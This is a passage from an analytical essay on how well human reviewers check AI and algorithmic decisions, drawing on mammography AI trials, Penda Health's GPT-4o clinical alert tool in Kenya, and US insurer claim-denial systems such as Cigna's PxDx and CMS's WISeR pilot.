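*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2026) reports the trial's main result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial aimed to rule out a rise of 20% or more, and narrowly did.

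The trial was too small to establish a reduction in later diagnoses, but news coverage made the result sound firmer. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on the journal's press release, reported that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. A Barcelona radiologist interviewed by Science Media Centre Spain (2026) called the reduction clinically relevant, which it would be if it were real. The same caution applies to the lower number of aggressive interval cancers, 43 against 59, which Gommers and colleagues present only as a description.

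Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both arms. The sensitivity figures require some caution because doctors found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI arm but only 11 fewer afterwards. In total, they diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI arm and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have given both arms about the same number of women with the disease.

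Many of the 65 extra cancers may be matched by cancers found in the control arm at the next screen. Others may be overdiagnosis, meaning cancers that would never have caused harm. Both kinds raise measured sensitivity. The types of cancer are fairly reassuring, since 53 of the 76 extra cancers found at screening were invasive, mostly small and with no spread to the lymph nodes, and low-grade DCIS did not increase. The next screening round should make the balance clearer, because the control arm ought to catch up if the AI was simply finding cancers earlier.

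### Spain: images that nobody reads

In Sweden, at least one radiologist read every woman's images. A trial in Córdoba, led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot, tested a strategy in which Transpara classified low-risk examinations as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. *Nature Medicine* published the results in March 2026, and Allegretto describes them in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

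Among 31,301 women, this strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and call-backs rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about 31 more cancers detected and 220 more call-backs. The ratio of about seven extra call-backs per extra cancer is close to the programme's usual ratio.

All the gain in cancer detection seems to have come from ordinary mammograms, where detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and call-backs by 1.3 percentage points. Both stayed about the same for tomosynthesis, which images the breast in thin slices, but the workload still fell by 65.5%.

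Eisemann and colleagues had estimated what would happen in Germany if nobody read the images tagged normal. Detection would stay 16.7% above the control group's and call-backs would fall by 15%, whereas in Córdoba call-backs rose by about as much. One possible reason is how call-backs were decided after the images were read. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the Córdoba programme, reports that any one reader could have a woman called back, with no consensus conference or arbitration. If that rule still applied, no panel could dismiss the extra false alarms that German conferences would have caught.

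In the Córdoba trial, radiologists also double-read every examination as usual, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*. This protected the women and let the researchers compare the AI's decisions with the radiologists'. A programme that adopted the strategy in routine screening would lose that comparison. It could ask radiologists to read a random sample of the low-risk images, but at the rate in Germany's AI group, a sample of 10,000 would contain only one or two cancers that they could find. The programme would have to rely mainly on counting interval cancers, which takes longer.

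### When the AI reads first

A reader study from Strasbourg, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), had a less favourable result. It used old mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Four radiologists acted as second readers. For each woman, a second reader saw boxes drawn by either another radiologist or an AI, then made the final decision. The researchers randomly varied which of the two had read first and whether they told the second reader which it was.

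| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Radiologist alone | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| AI, then radiologist | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Radiologist, then radiologist | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

Human review improved the AI's accuracy by almost 7 percentage points, but the combination was still less accurate than an average radiologist working alone. The AI's own accuracy was too low for review to make up the difference, because the researchers had set its threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity, and at that setting it raised far more false alarms than the radiologists did.

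When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that second readers overturned it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Knowing that it came from the AI also raised the share of readings in which they corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%. They rejected 63% of the AI's false boxes around large calcifications but only 21% of those around harmless masses.

The same scepticism also led them to miss some cancers. They dismissed 13 correct AI flags but no correct flags from a human first reader, which helps explain why a second reading raised sensitivity much less after an AI reading than after a human one.

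Across all 1,760 readings, second readers corrected 213 of 446 first-reader errors and overturned 68 of 1,314 correct opinions. Their catch rate was 48% and their wrong-overrule rate was 5%, nearly the same as the better group of imperfect reviewers in the refund example. Both rates are approximate because the counts combine AI and human first readers, and first readers are less accurate in these counts than in the table's averages.

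Cancer was also far more common in the study than in ordinary screening, and the readers had no earlier mammograms for comparison. Both differences probably affected the readers. The findings about how readers treated the AI are more useful than the accuracy figures, which depend on one product at one threshold.

### AI or routing?

None of the three screening studies separates the effect of the information the AI gives readers from the effect of using it to decide who reads which images. To do so, MASAI would have needed a third arm in which two radiologists read every image with AI support. The nearest substitute is the earlier Córdoba study, which used the same version of Transpara to show marks to both readers without changing who read which images. Hernström and colleagues summarise its results for ordinary mammograms.

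| Use of Transpara 1.7 | Cancers found per 1,000 | Call-backs | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Córdoba study: two readers for every image | 5.7 to 8.1 | 6.2% to 6.6% | Not reduced |
| MASAI: one or two readers | 5.0 to 6.4 | 1.9% to 2.1% | Down 44% |
| New Córdoba trial: no readers or two | 6.3 to 7.3 | 4.8% to 5.5% | Down 64% |

Detection rose in the earlier study without any routing, which suggests that much of the gain comes from the AI's information. This is weak evidence, because the study compared women screened with AI to women screened in an earlier period. MASAI provides stronger evidence, because its AI arm found more cancers even though most women in it had one reader instead of two. Removing a reader should lower detection, so the AI must have more than made up for the missing reader. The time savings, however, came from the routing.

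How the AI's information reaches the radiologist also seems to matter. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, an AI and one radiologist found only 4% more cancers than two radiologists. Exams with high AI scores went to a consensus discussion, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, so the radiologist did not have the AI's marks during the first reading. Hernström and colleagues think this may be why MASAI's gain was larger, although the two studies also used different AI products. Sossavi and colleagues cite a later analysis of ScreenTrustCAD in which flags from the AI got less weight in consensus discussions than flags from radiologists, as may also have happened in the NHS panels.

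The German alerts probably worked well partly because they were rare. The 110 radiologists in the AI group saw 2,233 in about 20 months, an average of one each per month, which is hardly enough to cause alert fatigue. At that rate, a radiologist can spend 99 seconds on an alert. The radiologists had also formed their own opinion before the alert appeared. In Strasbourg, the boxes were there from the start, and radiologists saw a false one on every third or fourth healthy breast, which gave them good reason to stop looking closely.

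## Clinics in Kenya: alerts that clinicians had to acknowledge

Clinicians at Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, use a tool called AI Consult. It sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and returns comments on possible mistakes, and the clinician then decides whether to change anything. A serious alert comes up in more than a third of visits. By comparison, a German radiologist saw an AI alert about once a month, always after clearing an image.

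Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and treat patients on their own. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how one of them, Vyonne Njeri, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and assumed he had a cold. An alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a defect. Njeri finds the advice helpful about half the time and says the rest is seldom wrong.

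### The version that clinicians had to ask for

Penda introduced the first version in February 2024. To use it, a clinician clicked a button, chose what to get feedback on and waited for the reply. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits and, even then, often ignored advice that was correct and easy to act on.

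Penda's own quality team checked 100 of the replies and found none unsafe. In a larger review by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a panel of physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. In 62% of the records, clinicians had left their notes unchanged after getting the advice.

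### Green, yellow and red

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Penda first tried calling the model when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The final design calls the model whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves to another.

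The model gives each entry one of three colours:

- green, for no concerns, appears as a tick
- yellow, for moderate concerns, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore
- red, for a possible danger to the patient, opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing

The green tick was needed because without it clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was on its way. A more annoying early fault occurred when a clinician closed a red alert while typing in a new field. The software treated this as leaving the field and called the model again. The model then assessed the half-written notes and produced another red alert.

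Acknowledging an alert doesn't commit the clinician to anything. They can close the window and carry on with the same plan.

### A threshold made of examples

In AI Consult, GPT-4o assigns the colour, following a system prompt that defines the three levels and gives examples of each. There is no numeric threshold to raise or lower, as researchers could in breast screening. Each stage of the visit has its own prompt, and the examples below come from three of them.

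| Stage | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | Adult with a sore throat and normal readings | Child with mild stomach pain and no arm measurement to check for malnutrition | Child with a cough and difficulty breathing, but no breathing rate |
| Tests | Strep test for a sore throat with inflamed tonsils | Strep test for a patient who also looks pale, but no blood count | Only a stool test for severe chest pain |
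| Treatment | Recommended antibiotic for a bladder infection | Right antibiotic for pneumonia, but perhaps for too few days | Only paracetamol for a severely dehydrated child |

Early settings produced too many red alerts, many of them about details missing from the patient's history. Asking for these details was reasonable, but recording them all would have required clinicians to write far more than they were used to. Penda therefore made the prompt more lenient by adding an instruction not to use red for "missing tangential information", such as the sexual history of a patient with a mild sore throat. Missing vital signs could still trigger a red alert, because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis.

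Other alerts didn't fit local practice. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) mentions alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. The published prompt includes an instruction not to expect these readings for children under 12.

A threshold written in words is easy for a doctor to read and change, but it can contradict itself. The yellow criteria in the vital signs prompt include a breathing complaint without a recorded breathing rate or oxygen level, but a later instruction and an example in the same prompt classify this as red. The colour depends on which instruction the model follows. A new version of the model might interpret the same words differently, so an operator would need to recheck the share of red alerts after every update.

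### What physicians found in the notes

Penda gave the second version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups. Their headline figure is 39,849 visits, but the group sizes in the paper add up to 39,579. (OpenAI's announcement gives the AI group as 20,859 visits and the paper as 20,589, so somebody probably swapped two digits.)

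For a random sample of 5,666 visits, 108 physicians read the notes without knowing which group the clinician belonged to. They rated the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. In the main study period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking histories than those without it, 10% fewer in choosing tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

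These are relative reductions. The paper's figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Even with the tool, about half of the treatment plans contained an error, although the standard was strict, since an unnecessarily broad antibiotic was enough for a score of 2.

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their agreement was between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference between groups harder to detect, so it probably didn't create this one. OpenAI paid for the study, selected the physicians and helped to analyse the results, so an independent repeat would be useful.

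The ratings can also be used to check the colours. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the last treatment result was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The colours ranked the visits in the right order, but many visits with a green result still had a treatment error. For tests, the colours were no use, because the error rate was about 30% whichever colour the clinician saw.

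### Visits that ended in red

To find out whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's final result for at least one part of the visit was red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the software calls the model again and the colour usually changes. Penda could calculate the same rate for clinicians without the tool because the software ran silently during their visits.

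At first the alerts made almost no difference. Both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts, found most of them sound, and concluded that the problem was how clinicians responded. They then began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment:

- respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others every week
- training sessions went through real cases in which a red alert had improved someone's care
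- each clinician received their own left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'
- managers praised the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well

The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes in the first place. The share of their visits in which the first result for any part was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they were learning from the alerts.

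The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% afterwards. Coaching may not explain all of the improvement, because during that first month Penda was also fixing the software, which had been slow to reply and did not always show red alerts. With coaching, the clinicians who left the most visits in red improved for a while but then slipped back.

One death shows why it matters whether an alert is visible. An infant who later died came in with vomiting, a fever and low oxygen, and the model produced several red alerts advising the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because this was early in the first month, before the software recorded acknowledgements. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the silent version had also produced red alerts, which were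 hidden from the clinician.

### The randomised trial

The 2025 study did not find a clear benefit for patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those treated with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered.

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes started days later. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, and described the trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Neither the patients nor the callers knew which group a patient was in.

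The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included a patient coming back with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency or hospital care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as failures.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

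Michigan Public reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", adding that it was not statistically significant. But in the raw counts, there were eight more failures with the tool than without it.

### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The likely reason is that the two groups of patients came from different clinics. Suppose that one clinic has sicker patients than another, and that the tool cuts failures by a quarter in both:

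| Treatment failures | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 16 of 400 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 10 of 1,000 (1%) | 3 of 400 (0.75%) |
| Both clinics | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) |

The tool helps in each clinic but looks harmful when the clinics' results are combined, because most of the patients treated with it were at the clinic where more treatments fail with or without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis avoids it by mainly comparing patients at the same clinic.

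The real trial was uneven in the same way. At the Zimmerman clinic, 73% of patients saw a clinician who had the tool, compared with 13% at the Pipeline clinic. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw total would make the tool look worse than it was. The estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. However, the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the clinics look more alike than they would in the raw data.

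The adjustment for individual clinicians may also have contributed. In a raw count, one busy clinician with many failures can add a lot to a group's total. The adjusted model attributes those failures partly to that clinician, so they count less in the estimate of the tool's effect.

Agweyu and colleagues don't explain the divergence, so both reasons are inferences. Failure counts for each clinic and clinician would show whether they are correct. The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect, but a result that changes direction with the method of analysis is weak evidence of either benefit or harm.

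### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. For each one, they rated the advice, recorded whether the clinician followed it, and judged whether that decision was justified.

| Experts' view of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 | 234 | 130 |
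| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 | 298 | 76 |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 | 6 | 14 | 11 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| All alerts | 1,000 | 195 | 573 | 232 |
| Decision justified | 284 | 180 | 86 | 18 |

The experts rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases (92%). Clinicians followed only 20% of this good advice in full and rejected 22%. Of the 42 pieces of bad advice, they followed 21% in full and rejected 40%. They were therefore better than chance at spotting bad advice, but just as likely to follow it in full as they were to follow good advice in full.

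If only outright rejection counts as correcting or overruling the AI, the catch rate was 40% and the wrong-overrule rate was 22%, nearly the same as those of the worst reviewers in the refund example. The catch rate is rough because it is based on 42 alerts. But clinicians rejected 206 good pieces of advice and only 17 bad ones, and no plausible error in the catch rate would change which number is larger.

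This doesn't mean that Penda should force clinicians to obey red alerts. The count treats all mistakes as equal, but a single dangerous prescription could do more harm than dozens of incomplete examinations. It also covers only cases in which an alert appeared, so it can't show how many mistakes the model missed.

The experts judged 716 of the decisions (71.6%) unjustified. The clinician had followed part of the advice in 487 of these, none of it in 214, and all of it in only 15. Clinicians left out something the experts thought they should have done far more often than they followed an alert in full, so automation bias was not the main problem here.

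The experts may have used the advice itself as their standard. They found 180 of the fully followed alerts justified, exactly the number of good alerts that clinicians followed in full, and the other 15 equal the number of neutral and bad ones. If the experts reasoned this way throughout, the 71.6% mostly repeats the finding that clinicians didn't fully follow advice the experts agreed with, and isn't separate evidence of poor judgment.

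The experts also worked from records, while the clinician had the patient in the room. In the 2025 study's survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A patient may also refuse a test or be unable to pay for it, and a busy clinician might not write that down.

### Better notes, but no measured benefit for patients

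The trial did find better notes in the tool group. The panel compared 2,000 visits and rated the notes on diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The odds of a higher rating were about 70% greater in the tool group on each measure. Several things could explain why this didn't lead to a measurable fall in treatment failures.

The simplest explanation is that failures were rare. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out that much of primary care deals with common conditions, including some that get better by themselves. Correctly diagnosing a cold, for example, makes little difference to how long it lasts. The trial had enough patients to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but expecting an effect that large was optimistic for a tool that had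 cut treatment errors by 13%.

The adjusted results suggest about five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. Reliably detecting an effect of that size would take somewhat more than 30,000 patients, according to the standard sample-size formula with the trial's own allowance for differences between clinicians. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told reporters that about 139,000 would be needed. His figure seems to come from a calculation for hospital admissions and deaths, which are much rarer than treatment failures.

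Partial uptake would also have diluted any benefit. Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool, because they wanted to measure its effect in ordinary practice. The 2025 study had shown that clinicians changed little without encouragement. If partial uptake is the main obstacle, coaching might produce a benefit that this trial could not. Some of the advice may have reached the comparison group too, since clinicians from both groups worked in the same buildings and could talk about their cases.

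Even when a clinician accepts the tool's advice, the patient may not get the test or treatment. In both groups, only 5% to 6% of the patients whom clinicians identified as at risk of diabetes were tested for it. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 17% started treatment in the tool group and 24% in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. A plausible but largely untested explanation is that clinics lacked a suitable test or drug, or that patients couldn't afford it. Some clinicians asked Penda to update the tool with medicines that were available locally. But Penda's clinics have laboratories and pharmacies on site, and neither study measured how often a test or drug was missing.

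The ratings may have partly rewarded more complete notes, because the physicians could judge only what was written down. If a clinician examined a child's chest but didn't record the examination, an alert that prompted them to record it would raise the score without changing the child's care. In the 2025 study, the largest improvement was in history-taking, and by the end the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. In the trial, clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record. When Korom and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the 2025 notes, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. The researchers acknowledge that the difference may be because a similar model had already been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

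Documentation can't explain all of the results, because prescriptions, which are decisions about care, also changed. In the 2025 study, the share of visits with an inappropriate medicine fell from 59% to 52%. One red alert led a clinician to cancel an unnecessary antibiotic for a toddler with diarrhoea. In the trial, spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents. But clinicians prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often in both groups (76% with the tool and 79% without).

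Better prescribing may not look better in the outcomes researchers collect. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who received an inappropriate medicine went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. They suspect that some patients expect medicine and look for it at another clinic or pharmacy if they don't get it. Correctly refusing an antibiotic could therefore leave a patient less satisfied, with no visible improvement in health.

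The trial probably couldn't detect a benefit mainly because the outcomes were rare, but there may also have been no benefit. Laboratory and pharmacy records could help distinguish between the other explanations, because they show which tests patients had and which drugs they took home, regardless of how well the clinician wrote the notes.

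## Health insurance denials: how much review a doctor's sign-off involves

At Penda's clinics, clinicians made the decisions and the software commented on them. At US health insurers, by contrast, software often picks out a claim to refuse, and a doctor who works for the insurer approves the refusal. Many states require a doctor's review before an insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds, but a signature doesn't show how much reviewing the doctor did.

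The flagged claims form the review queue. A doctor who approves payment for a flagged claim corrects the software's error if the plan covers the care, but wrongly overrules the software if it doesn't.

### Cigna: 300,000 denials in 100 hours

In 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how the insurer Cigna handled some claims for common tests and treatments. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") used a list of the conditions for which Cigna accepted each procedure, and flagged a claim for denial if the condition wasn't on the list. PxDx matched codes using rules written by people, not a learned model, but it raises the same question about human review because a doctor still had to approve the denials it proposed.

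Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one said 50 claims took 10 seconds. By comparison, radiologists in the German screening study spent a median of 16 seconds examining mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal.

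A doctor who signs every denial catches no wrong denials and overturns no correct ones, so the review changes nothing. Nobody has published how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. A mismatch might mean the test was pointless, or that the patient had a good reason for it that the list didn't cover, and the doctor would have to open the file to find out.

Nick van Terheyden's doctor in Maryland suspected that he lacked vitamin D and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay for the test. When van Terheyden appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled in his favour seven months after the test.

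Fast review was part of the business case for PxDx. Former executives said that an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse and a doctor look at the claim. The tests on the PxDx list typically cost about as much, so it had been cheaper for Cigna to pay. When Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per refusal, probably less than a proper review would have cost. In another company document, Cigna predicted that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

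Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right codes, and that the reviews take place after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care. It also rejected the description of doctors denying claims without examining them, but declined to answer further questions. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes a company statement that only a small subset of services goes through PxDx. Cigna's account of the approvals may well be true, but it doesn't explain how a doctor could examine a claim in 1.2 seconds.

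Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. In 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*). Three of the six patients could not challenge the use of PxDx, because a Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter with every PxDx denial and had sent none for their claims, and the patients had no evidence to the contrary. According to Thomson Reuters, the judge also dismissed all six patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.

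The other three patients could still argue that Cigna broke its legal duties by using PxDx in place of a doctor's review. The ruling did not settle whether the reviews were lawful, because a judge at this stage decides only whether a claim is plausible. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Other insurers have also denied that an algorithm handled a patient's claim, and Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients can find it hard to prove otherwise.

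### nH Predict: how far staff could disagree

UnitedHealth's nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The company uses it in Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide government-funded cover, mostly to older people. Patients' families sued in 2023, alleging that the tool has an error rate of more than 90%, based on the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

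The complaint also alleges that UnitedHealth disciplined and fired employees who departed from the tool's projections, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites a report by the health news site STAT that managers set a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the projected number of days.

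For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is about five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, employees had almost no room to disagree with the projection. If it applied to an employee's average, a longer stay for one patient would have to be offset by shorter stays for others. Either way, an employee could spend an hour on a patient's file, conclude that the projection was wrong, and still have a strong reason to follow it, which a measure of time per case would not detect.

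UnitedHealth says that it uses nH Predict only as a guide to the care a patient may need, and that it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The families argue that UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that medical staff would make coverage decisions. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to hand over internal records, including any that show whether it designed the tool to override doctors' judgment (summarized in Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending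 Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) later reset the deadlines for evidence on whether the families can sue on behalf of other patients. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

### Why appeal reversals are not an error rate

The complaint's 90% figure covers only denials that somebody appealed. People are probably more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, or a relative with time to fill in the forms, so these denials aren't a fair sample of all denials.

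HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, has better data on prior authorization, which means asking the insurer for approval before treatment. According to a summary by PALTmed (2026), an association for people who work in nursing-home medicine, 19 companies that together cover about 86% of Medicare Advantage members denied 12% of requests for nursing facility admissions in June 2024. Patients and care providers appealed 18% of those denials, and the companies overturned 95% of those appealed.

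Out of 1,000 requests, that is 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals. The other 98 denials went unchallenged. If all 98 were correct, about 17% of the denials were wrong. If all 98 were wrong, the share was 99%. In general, if *a* is the share of denials that people appeal and *r* is the share of appeals that succeed:

*a* × *r* ≤ share of denials that were wrong ≤ *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)

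Across all Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024, people appealed 11.5% of denials and at least partly won 80.7% of those appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. Because the other 88.5% of denials were not appealed, the share of all denials that would be at least partly overturned on appeal could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, a range too wide to be of much use.

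Even these limits assume that every reversal corrects an error and every failed appeal confirms a correct denial. But an insurer may reverse a denial because it received a document that was missing the first time, and van Terheyden's first appeal failed even though the outside reviewer later found that his test was necessary. The reversal rate can also change without any change in the quality of the denials. If an insurer made appeals easier, more people with weak cases might appeal, and the rate would fall.

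The inspector general concluded only that insurers had initially refused some people necessary care, and that the unappealed denials were a concern. That seems right. Mary Beth Donahue of the Better Medicare Alliance, which supports Medicare Advantage, told MedCity News (2026) that the data are out of date because insurers have since dropped more than 15% of prior authorizations in these plans.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which developed nH Predict, processed half the requests. It denied 14%, compared with 11% for insurers that processed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, according to the American Hospital Association. Insurers overturned 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures suggest that naviHealth was too strict in at least some cases, but they concern admissions, while nH Predict estimates the length of a stay.

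### WISeR: a clinician must confirm each refusal

Traditional Medicare, which the US government runs itself, has seldom required prior authorization. In January 2026, its administrator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), started a six-year pilot called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot covers 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. A different technology company reviews the requests in each state.

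Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor sends in a request with the patient's medical records, and the company uses software and clinical staff to check it against Medicare's existing coverage rules, normally within three days. Before the company refuses a request, a clinician must review it and confirm that it doesn't meet the rules. The treating doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician who has expertise in the condition. Doctors can also treat the patient without asking first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

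The company earns money when a refusal stands:

payment = average Medicare cost of the service × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount accounts for refusals that Medicare would have made without the pilot. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%. For a $4,000 service with a 10% discount, the company would earn $900 for a refusal, or $810 with the worst quality score, and nothing for an approval.

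CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards against unjustified refusals. A company gets at most one payment per patient for a given service, covers the cost of processing every resubmission, and loses the payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payments or remove a company from the pilot.

These safeguards reduce the incentive to refuse but don't remove it. In the example, a refusal with a 75% chance of reversal would still save the company $225 on average, before the cost of handling the challenge. If the doctor and patient give up, the company keeps the full $900. This incentive doesn't show that any company has refused requests to save money, but it makes the reviewing clinician's independence more important, and that clinician works for the company.

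### The first results from WISeR

CMS had released no comprehensive data by June 2026, according to a letter from lawmakers published by Rep. DelBene's office (2026). Many of the available figures come from documents that EFF, a digital rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of the two, Virtix Health, which covers Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

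The Texas figures are the most useful for judging the human review. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a *Washington Post* report that 62% of requests were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that failed at first, or 58%. If this was the review that CMS requires before a refusal, the physicians were doing much more than signing. But some of the approvals may have followed a resubmission with better paperwork. It is also unknown how many of the 22 approvals, or of the 16 remaining refusals, were correct, so neither the catch rate nor the wrong-overrule rate can be calculated.

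Refusal rates are also hard to compare. The Ohio company, Innovaccer, told CMS that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready. Since the summer, doctors with high approval rates have been able to skip the process. A larger share of the remaining requests will therefore come from doctors with lower approval rates, so the refusal rate could rise even if reviewers judge requests the same way.

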